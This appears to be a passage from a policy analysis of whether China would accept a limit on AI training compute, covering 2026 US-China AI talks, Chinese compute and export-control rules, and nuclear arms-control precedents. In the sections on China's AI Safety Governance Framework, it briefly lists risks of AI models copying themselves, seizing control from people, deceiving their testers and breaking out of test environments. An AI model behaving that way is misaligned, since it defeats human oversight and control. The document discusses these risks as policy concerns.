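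Chen is a minister, so his article carries more weight than most signed articles. The subject also falls within his field, since his ministry is responsible for protecting state security against foreign governments. A compute ceiling would require foreign inspectors to visit Chinese data centres, and the ministry would very likely have a say in whether to admit them. Chen's article suggests that the ministry would be hard to persuade.

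### Would Beijing have rejected a symmetric slowdown?

In September, Chinese officials and newspapers objected mostly to American dominance, chip controls, and China being described as a threat and left out. They did not claim that slower AI would be a mistake if every country slowed down together. The legal scholar Salib (2026) concludes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A limit without that effect would avoid this objection.

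Sinha describes a mathematical model that helps explain why the September replies leave the question open. In a preprint, researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute model a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and how uncertain they are that the prize exists. There are four possible outcomes:

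- In "Safe Harmony", both players pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up.

Sinha thinks Amodei wanted export controls because he assumed China would behave as in Subversion. But a Chinese government in the Trust situation would also have rejected his plan, which called for tighter restrictions on China while American companies slowed down only as far as they could without losing the lead. Guo would have complained about confrontation whether the government secretly wanted a mutual pause or was determined to win.

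Sinha also infers from the model that Subversion ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply shrinks. If that is right, and if Chinese leaders believe Guo's remark about AI getting out of control, that remark matters more than his remark about threat narratives. Bauschard sees a related danger in keeping a very large lead. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were about to build human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A limit that held both countries to the same level would reduce Beijing's fear of a permanent American advantage.

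Some evidence also suggests that Beijing would not warmly receive a compute ceiling. By 14 September, President Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown, so Beijing could have offered to slow down if the Americans did, with little risk that Washington would accept and a good chance of looking like the more responsible power. Guo made no such offer on either day, and the newspaper passages that foreign outlets quoted didn't contain one either.

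Beijing's answer may simply reflect that a spokesperson cannot make policy over a weekend. Or Chinese leaders may not want to endorse slower AI even in principle, because someone might later hold them to it. Bloomberg's reporting, which Mint summarises, gives some support to the second explanation. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, and the government has presented AI as a way to raise growth and national power.

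The September exchange is therefore strong evidence that Beijing would reject a ceiling whose sponsors said it would keep America ahead, but weak evidence about how it would receive a uniform per-run ceiling. A national freeze is an intermediate case, because its sponsors might sincerely want only safety, but the treaty would still fix US compute at a multiple of China's.

### From Geneva to an AI dialogue

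Chinese and American officials had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, under the Biden administration. Daniel Remler, one of the American participants, told NDTV in September 2026 that both countries see AI as one of their most important areas of competition, but that their leaders have to weigh it against everything else, "from the war in Iran to rare earths".

The talks resumed in September 2026 under the economic and trade consultations, the regular meetings at which the two countries negotiate tariffs. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the latest round, held in the United States, had included the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He listed topics from the trade talks, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but did not say what the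 officials had discussed about AI.

Putting AI under the trade talks lets negotiators bargain with tariffs and purchases as well as rules on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handles the subject for the United States, and his usual counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade. But trade officials do not usually know how to verify the size of a training run, and an AI agreement could collapse because of a dispute over something else.

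Xi was in the United States on a state visit at the time. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published on 26 September, reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout its report. The name could matter in a later negotiation, because an agreement on superintelligence would presumably cover only systems more capable than people, most or all of which do not exist yet, whereas an agreement on AI could cover chips and models already in use.

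An incident channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers have kept since the Cold War. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain, before the other side retaliated, that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would not limit either country's compute, but it would require each government to admit failures to its main rival. A government that gets used to doing that may find inspections easier to accept.

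Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the dialogue should protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

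The plan for pre-release testing is the part closest to a limit. China has proposed testing by risk level since 2023, so the subject fits both governments' positions. If their experts agreed on how to measure dangerous abilities, the governments would have a basis for agreeing that developers should not release, or should not build, a model that exceeded some level. Bessent did not suggest that they would go that far, and exchanging best practices does not oblige either side to adopt the other's.

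### The November chip rule

Washington kept tightening its controls as the dialogue was starting. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both said they opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026).

Chinese companies have used remote access, renting some of the best American chips over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia. In September, NDTV described this as a harder loophole to close than the unfair copying of American companies' work. So the rule threatened some of the computing power that Chinese developers could use despite the earlier controls.

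Rented chips would also complicate a national freeze. Negotiators would have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts toward Malaysia's total or China's. If it counted toward China's, every American restriction before the signing would lower the total at which the treaty froze China, and Beijing would have reason to suspect Washington of tightening its rules for that purpose. Under a uniform per-run ceiling, Washington would not gain directly from such tactics, though a Chinese company without enough chips still could not reach the limit.

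China's protest did not stop the summit. In the same Global Times article, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said the two sides had to manage their differences over these measures to keep relations from worsening, and that the United States should take concrete steps to address the problems it had created. In September, the newspaper had described an essay as a silent cold war. Two months later, in a warm report on Xi's meeting with Trump, it covered a restriction and the official protest in two sentences. How strongly China criticizes a measure depends on the state of the relationship as well as on the measure itself.

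China also has more to bargain with than when the controls began in 2022. Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles, drones and much other equipment, and the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV. Beijing has also avoided buying the H200 chips that Trump approved for sale, to develop its own chip industry. An American offer to sell chips in exchange for a ceiling would therefore appeal to Beijing less than it might seem. An offer to end the controls altogether might appeal more, especially if it covered chipmaking equipment, which China would need to make its own chips.

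### The Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year. They were friendly in public, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that agricultural trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

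The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. None of the remarks Xinhua attributes to Trump are about AI.

Xi's sentence goes slightly further than the September agreement because coordination, unlike an exchange of views, requires governments to change what they do. It is also the highest-ranking Chinese statement on AI in this sequence. More senior sources were generally less hostile. Global Times was the most hostile in September, the foreign ministry was milder, and Xi asked Trump for cooperation. Chen Yixin was an exception, both senior and hostile, but his subject was export controls.

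On the American side, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments confirm it, the agreement would go well beyond Xi's 2024 statement with Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. So far the only evidence for it is Bessent's description. Xi's general phrase about human control could include military decisions, but Xinhua does not report a separate agreement on them.

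*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, went further, reporting that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's readout contains no such agreement, and the one Bessent described was about military decisions. The BigGo article also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what it means. They are unlikely to have agreed on how to limit it without first settling what it is, so the report of an agreement on guardrails deserves very little weight until either government confirms it.

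### Which subjects were on the table

The table compares the Chinese and American accounts of the talks from September to November.

| Subject | Chinese accounts | American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | Exchange views; strengthen communication and coordination | Protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings |
| Serious incidents | A communication channel | A direct channel for prompt warnings |
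| Testing models before release | Not mentioned | Exchange best practices |
| Human control | AI should always remain under it | Keep human judgement in command |
| Military decisions | Not mentioned | Humans should always be involved |
| A limit on compute or capability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both sides describe a channel for emergencies and a shared interest in human control. The Americans also mention two practical subjects that the Chinese do not. Chinese readouts are usually brief and general, so the omission probably reflects style more than disagreement.

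No account mentions a limit on compute use or model capability. Officials could have discussed one privately, particularly at the September dialogue, whose AI agenda the commerce ministry did not publish. But governments tend to announce early talks on arms limits because they want credit for them, and neither government has claimed credit here.

### Trump's refusal

Nobody has tested China with a symmetric proposal, partly because the American president does not want one. Mint reports that in September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax", and that critics of the technology were playing into the hands of those who did not want it to succeed, who "could also be China". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

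Trump suggested that slowing AI would please China, while Global Times said the purpose of the proposal was to hold China back. Mint saw a similarity between Beijing's response and Trump's, since neither welcomed the call. But Trump denied that AI could escape human control, while Guo asked for prompt safeguards to prevent it.

At the APEC meeting in China on 19 November, Trump again opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasted Trump's opposition with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

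Xi can therefore call for coordination and human control knowing that Trump will not respond with a treaty that limits Chinese data centres. If Washington proposed equal limits, Xi would have to choose between his statements on human control and his plans for more computing power, and he has not indicated since September which he would choose. Ng expects the two presidents to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

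## What China builds and restricts at home

When Chinese officials write for other Chinese officials, they set targets, give tasks to ministries and impose duties on companies. Since 2023, those documents have both promoted and restricted AI. The government wants much more computing power and wants AI in nearly every industry. It also screens AI products before the public can use them, and in October 2026 it proposed an export control that depends partly on how much compute went into training a model.

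### Computing power

In October 2023 the industry ministry and five other agencies set 2025 targets for China of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power, with 35 per cent of it "intelligent", meaning suited to AI. One EFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. The ministry later put intelligent computing power in 2025 at 1,590 EFLOPS, according to *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

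On paper, that is about fifteen times the target for AI computing, but much of the difference may come from how operations were counted. AI chips perform many more operations per second on the short, imprecise numbers used in AI than on the longer numbers used in general computing, and the 2023 planners appear to have counted operations on the longer ones. The two figures therefore don't establish whether China beat its target, or by how much.

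China's AI chips have a combined rated speed of 1,590 EFLOPS, enough in theory to perform 10^26 operations in under 18 hours. No developer can use all of them for one run, because they belong to many owners in many places, and they never run at their full rated speed. The largest training runs behind released Chinese models have used only about 2×10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The number of good chips one company can gather, or is willing to use, for a single run seems to limit Chinese developers more than the national total does.

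### "AI Plus"

The State Council launched the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the penetration of new-generation smart devices and AI agents are more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The programme also covers AI chips and very large computing clusters, but as infrastructure to support these uses.

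Ministries have since written versions for their own fields. One for manufacturing, dated 25 December 2025, appears in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions* (2026).

Results so far are hard to compare with the targets. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that more than 30 per cent of manufacturers above a certain size were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). In July 2026 his ministry also gave a figure of more than 30 per cent for major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Neither figure measures the devices and agents in the State Council's target.

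Premier Li Qiang reviewed the programme at a State Council meeting on 16 October 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026), the meeting concluded that practical use should drive technical innovation, and that China should build on its complete range of industries and its engineering skill. It also called for planning computing and electricity together. On safety, it used the domestic *tongchou* formula for development and security and asked for measures that vary by industry and risk.

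This strategy is more about using AI than training the largest model. A factory that uses AI agents on its production lines needs computing power whenever they run, but it usually doesn't need the most capable model.

### The five-year plan and domestic chips

The Party's Central Committee set the direction of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) in October 2025, and the national legislature took up the full plan in March 2026. The Committee's recommendations call for carrying out "AI Plus" across the board. The Committee used more urgent language about chips, demanding "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs along the whole supply chain. It put chips first in a list that also includes machine tools and basic software, all fields in which China has depended on foreign suppliers.

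Chinese companies have begun to report large training runs on domestic hardware. On 30 June 2026, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Meituan trained it entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Trivium China (2026). In November, China Telecom disclosed that it had used 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips for the main training stage of a smaller model, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). Both accounts rely on the companies' own statements.

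A cluster the size of Meituan's matters for a compute ceiling because it could probably perform 10^26 operations in several months. At the processing rate in the 2025 draft treaty, 50,000 Nvidia H100s would need a little over three weeks, but Chinese chips are generally slower, and training runs often get less than half of a chip's rated speed. A run that size would be expensive, but it now seems possible on domestic chips.

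### What a ceiling would stop

A national freeze would slow both data-centre construction and "AI Plus", since every new agent in a factory or hospital would have to share the existing chips. Huawei and its rivals could still sell replacements for ageing Nvidia chips, so China could still become self-sufficient in chips. But the chipmakers would lose most of the growing market that is supposed to pay for their efforts to catch up.

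A uniform per-run ceiling would affect almost none of this, but the largest models that Chinese companies plan might exceed it. In September 2026 Alibaba announced that it would develop models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Whether training them would exceed the ceiling depends on how much data Alibaba uses and how many of each model's parameters are active at a time.

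### Approval before launch

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. More than 700 products had completed the filing by December 2025, according to China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*.

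The assessment mostly concerns the model's answers. Under guidance that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024, providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable answers is content that violates "core socialist values". Other categories cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights.

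The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a model of any size and use it internally, including to help build the next one, without filing under these rules. A compute ceiling would apply before training began.

In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao, founder of Hello China Tech, compared this system with Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. He sees the main difference as who gets access and when. Amodei's evaluators would work inside the company during development, with checkpoints when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside the company. Zhao also points out that Amodei's proposal is not American regulation.

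Zhao thinks the Chinese approach works best when the regulator can identify one company running one service. It works less well when a developer releases a model's weights (the values of its parameters) for anyone to download, because the release may not count as a public service and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers release many of China's best models this way.

Chinese regulators already have some of the powers that a compute ceiling would require. They can demand information about how a company trained its model, and companies are used to asking for permission. But officials would have to learn to verify how much compute a company used, because their experience is in judging models' answers.

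### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 addresses more extreme dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. It included a short warning that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, a year later, added a third category for wider secondary effects and a principle of preventing loss of control. It proposed grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, rather than by training compute.

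In version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 names the three dangers that most worry the international AI safety community: models that improve themselves, models that deceive their testers, and models that break out of test environments. Zhao adds that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, whereas the Interim Measures mostly cover launch.

The Framework is guidance, and a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it. Zhao is clear that the Framework gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to watch training. TC260 has followed it with further non-binding work on AI agents, including a guide to developing them securely, which it opened for consultation on 18 September.

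Still, the Framework is some evidence that Chinese authorities mean more than censorship when they talk about AI safety. In it, TC260, which writes technical standards for China, listed self-improvement as a risk two days after Amodei gave it as a reason to slow down. TC260 must have written most of the text before his essay appeared, so it probably reached that view independently. It could fairly easily go on to argue that some training should not happen, but it has not done so.

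The government may make some of this binding. In early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission said China was speeding up new safety standards and wanted to build security measures into the development process, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### The draft export list

The draft export-control list is the only Chinese document here that contains a compute threshold. On 16 October 2026, the day of Li Qiang's meeting, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 23 AI technologies among them, and the rest belong to biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 6 of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according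 to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The table follows the list in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Most entries apply only above some level of performance.

| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Services trained on China's "core data" | Services trained on "important data"; core technology of the leading models |
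| AI agents | High-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, tool use and collaboration between agents |
| Cybersecurity | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Detecting synthetic media | Verification systems for risks in cross-border data transfers | Highly accurate detectors of AI-generated media |
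| Hardware | None | Design of some AI and memory chips; ways of linking more than 10,000 AI accelerators |
| Language | None | Voice recognition and translation of Chinese and minority languages |

For the leading models, "core technology" includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A company would need a licence to export these if the model meets any of three tests.

The first test is training compute of at least 10^26 operations. President Biden used the same number in a 2023 executive order, and California uses it in its law on frontier AI. ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest would need about five times as much compute.

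A model also qualifies if it has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above that line, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. This test is better suited to the way Chinese companies save compute. In a "mixture of experts" design, only part of the model processes each piece of text. China Telecom's model has 285 billion parameters but activates 17 billion at a time, so it needs much less compute to train than its size suggests. However, a company can avoid the test by keeping its model just under the threshold, at 1.9 trillion parameters.

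The remaining test is whether the model ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, global usage, safety or training efficiency, so a fairly small model could qualify by topping one narrow ranking. The draft does not specify which organisation would do the ranking.

The drafters evidently doubted that compute could identify the models they cared about, and a Chinese negotiator might well ask that any treaty also define models by parameters or capabilities.

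### Exceptions and registration

The export controls have generous exceptions. They don't cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The commerce ministry also promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, so exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reported them, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or an API, but installing it on their own servers would count as an export.

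One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of them. ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be sold to Meta. Beijing later had the deal reversed.

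Registration has not stopped releases. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in showing that the system worked smoothly.

The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted the list since. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note of 1 December, describes the final scope as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the list as a proposal. Beijing's control on some legged robots, announced on 30 November, is a separate measure.

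### A threshold for export, not for training

The draft would not stop a Chinese company from training a model with 10^26 or 10^27 operations, or from selling access to it worldwide. The company would need permission only to export the underlying technology, so the threshold implies that a model is valuable or sensitive, but not that it is too dangerous to build.

The commerce ministry also said it would promptly remove technologies from the catalogue when they were no longer advanced, according to answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). This kind of export threshold rises as technology advances, whereas a compute ceiling would have to stay fixed while everyone's chips improved.

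The draft would nevertheless make a ceiling easier to administer. Companies would have to know how much compute they had used, and officials would have to judge whether their figures were credible. Both would therefore find a treaty that used the same unit, and perhaps the same number, familiar. But the draft would make inspection harder. If foreign inspectors needed to see source code or training methods to confirm the size of a training run, the company might need an export licence to show them. Beijing could grant the licence, but security officials worried about foreign access would have another chance to object.

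### China's complaint and China's controls

Beijing complains about technology barriers, but it now proposes to restrict exports of its own best models and chip designs on national security grounds. Three months before the proposal, Xi warned other governments against overstretching the concept of national security.

The commerce ministry defends the proposed export controls mainly on safety grounds. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson gave the example of AI that writes malicious code, which could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if criminals or other non-state groups obtained it. The ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and said that all the major economies control exports in these fields.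 It promised easier terms for exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building and shared technology.

The defence is convincing for malicious code but much less so for memory-chip design or the translation of minority languages. ChinaTalk sorts the entries by apparent purpose and puts those on frontier models, chips and clusters mainly under intellectual property protection. It adds that Xi does not separate this purpose from national security, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on it. If ChinaTalk is right, the compute threshold is meant more to guard trade secrets than to prevent an accident.

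State media have also defended the list as a response to American restrictions and a way to avoid losing Chinese technology to the United States. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, published in Global Times, argues that the controls follow international practice and World Trade Organization rules. It complains that American investment rules have pushed Chinese companies to move abroad, citing an AI video company that transferred its whole team and technology to the United States.

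The two countries' controls differ in that American rules target China specifically, while China's draft would apply to buyers everywhere. Foreign companies could also still download open Chinese models or pay to use closed ones. But the promise to WAICO members gives better terms to countries in an organisation Beijing founded, which is awkward for a government that opposes exclusive groups. The ministry also cites other countries' export controls as a precedent, although it spent years condemning the most important of them.

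One of China's own ministries has cited human control as a reason for restricting a technology, and has proposed a count of operations as one of the tests. That makes it harder for Beijing to object in principle to a limit on AI proposed for the same reason.

Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious about releasing models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. The draft list is probably one reason, but Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing a model in August, two months before the list appeared. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm". None of these companies has said it will train smaller models.

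## How China has treated earlier international limits

No government appears to have formally asked China to accept a hard limit on AI. Other governments have asked it to limit nuclear tests, nuclear warheads, greenhouse gases and refrigerants, each time after richer or better-armed countries had a long head start. China signed the test ban and joined the refrigerant agreement. It took almost three decades to adopt an absolute emissions target, and it still refuses to negotiate limits on its warheads.

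### The nuclear test ban

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, so members could keep their warheads but could not test new designs. China had tested far less than the United States and the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, gives final totals of 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France, and 45 each for Britain and China.

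China conducted two nuclear tests a year from 1994 to 1996 while it negotiated the test ban treaty, though the United States had stopped testing in 1992. The Independent reported in June 1996 that China had insisted for a year that it would continue until the treaty took effect. That month, China said it would instead test once more and stop by the end of September. Canada's delegate called on it to stop at once, according to the United Nations' *Delegates at Disarmament Conference Regret Chinese Nuclear Test, Urge Restraint* (1996). China carried out its last test on 29 July, the day the final round of talks opened, and began a moratorium the next day.

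In the statement announcing the moratorium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated as *INFCIRC/522* (1996), the government said it had built a "capable and effective nuclear self-defense force". By its own account, China stopped testing when it had the force it needed. Almost any government in that position would have said the same, but the timing is consistent with the claim.

China bargained hard over three terms. One was an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for large construction and mining projects. China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, argued that no arms control treaty should hinder its members' scientific and economic development, and that this mattered especially to a populous country with few natural resources. China could make a very similar argument against a compute ceiling by citing the right to development. But in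 the same speech Sha accepted a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, provided that a later conference could reconsider it, according to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996).

China was less flexible about inspections. The United States wanted a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to be enough to approve one. China wanted two-thirds and settled for 30 votes, four more than a simple majority. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Beijing had calculated that with a threshold of 30, the United States and its allies could not push through an inspection whatever the evidence. Washington gave way because China might otherwise not have signed. Sha also rejected inspections based on spies' reports and said inspections should be a last resort.

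The third term set when the treaty would take effect. China, Britain and Russia insisted on waiting for every country capable of a nuclear explosion to join, and the final text listed 44 states that had to ratify. This condition protected China from being bound while others stayed free. India, one of the 44, refused to sign. The treaty has never entered into force, so China is not legally bound by its full terms.

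China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the first day it could, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said in the ministry's *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020) that American talk of resuming tests made ratification "extremely difficult". China's moratorium on testing appears to have held, since the Arms Control Association lists no Chinese test after July 1996. But the US government alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the allegations.

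The nuclear test ban is the best evidence that China will accept a limit while it is behind. The United States had carried out almost 23 times as many tests as China and would keep what it had learned from them. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, attributes China's decision to accept the ban partly to its nuclear doctrine. A country that pledges no first use of nuclear weapons needs only enough of them to retaliate. The report also says economic development was Beijing's priority and required a peaceful environment.

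Other developing countries may also have influenced Beijing. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha recalls that Beijing decided at the last minute to support an extension of only 25 years. He says he got the decision reversed, partly by pointing out that many developing countries were sponsoring an indefinite extension and that opposing them would be "politically wrong". Sha gave this account 21 years later and credits himself with the reversal. If the account is accurate, support from the Global South can make Beijing more willing to accept a limit. China was also one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so a permanent treaty preserved its advantage.

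### Three-way nuclear arms talks

In 2019 the Trump administration said it wanted China to join the United States and Russia in a new nuclear arms agreement. The existing treaty, New START, limited those two countries to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China had about 290 warheads of all kinds, compared with 6,185 for the United States and 6,490 for Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. That July, a Chinese spokesperson said China would not take part.

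A year later Fu said China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the Americans were ready to come down to China's level, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. He added that he knew this would not happen. In the interview that October, he called the invitation a ploy to give Washington a pretext for leaving New START. Thomas Countryman, the Arms Control Association's chairman, had made a similar accusation to Congress. China's refusal would be stronger evidence of its attitude to arms limits if the offer had been more serious.

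China refused to negotiate even though an equal limit at the American level would not have required it to give up any warheads. China was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, so under New START's counting rules it would have had only about 20 deployed warheads, all attributed to bombers. Countryman told Congress that holding China to the New START limits would mean either approving a fivefold increase in its stockpile or cutting American and Russian forces to its level.

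Fu's explanation was mostly about fairness, but he also defended secrecy. He said China's force was so small that it needed some ambiguity about its numbers to deter an attack, especially with the United States building missile defences. An enemy that knew exactly how many missiles China had could plan to destroy them all. This is discouraging for a uniform per-run ceiling, which would also set an equal limit above China's present level, because Beijing might accept the limit but still object to having its compute measured. But Washington never gave China a detailed treaty to consider, and the Arms Control Association complained that the US proposals were no longer than a sound bite.

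China expanded its nuclear arsenal in the following years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. The American stockpile was therefore about eight times the size of China's, down from about 21 times. In 2020 Fu had said that China saw no need to enlarge its nuclear forces "too much". A freeze agreed that year would have prevented most of the growth that followed.

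New START expired on 5 February 2026. Later that month, after Washington again asked China to join a three-way agreement, the spokesperson Mao Ning called the demand unfair, irrational and unviable, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). She refused again on 16 October. Sputnik's Chinese service quotes her as saying it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" (in translation), wording that leaves room for a different answer later.

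On 19 November, Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not agree on any limits. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted. This omission is weak evidence of a concession, particularly since Mao had repeated the refusal a month earlier. Trump said on the morning of the meeting that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. If he was describing a real exchange, Beijing would accept a freeze in return for a large American reduction.

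A limit on launchers might be easier for China to accept. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that Beijing might accept a voluntary commitment to New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because China is unlikely to reach it. A voluntary commitment would also avoid some of the difficulty over inspections.

### Greenhouse gases

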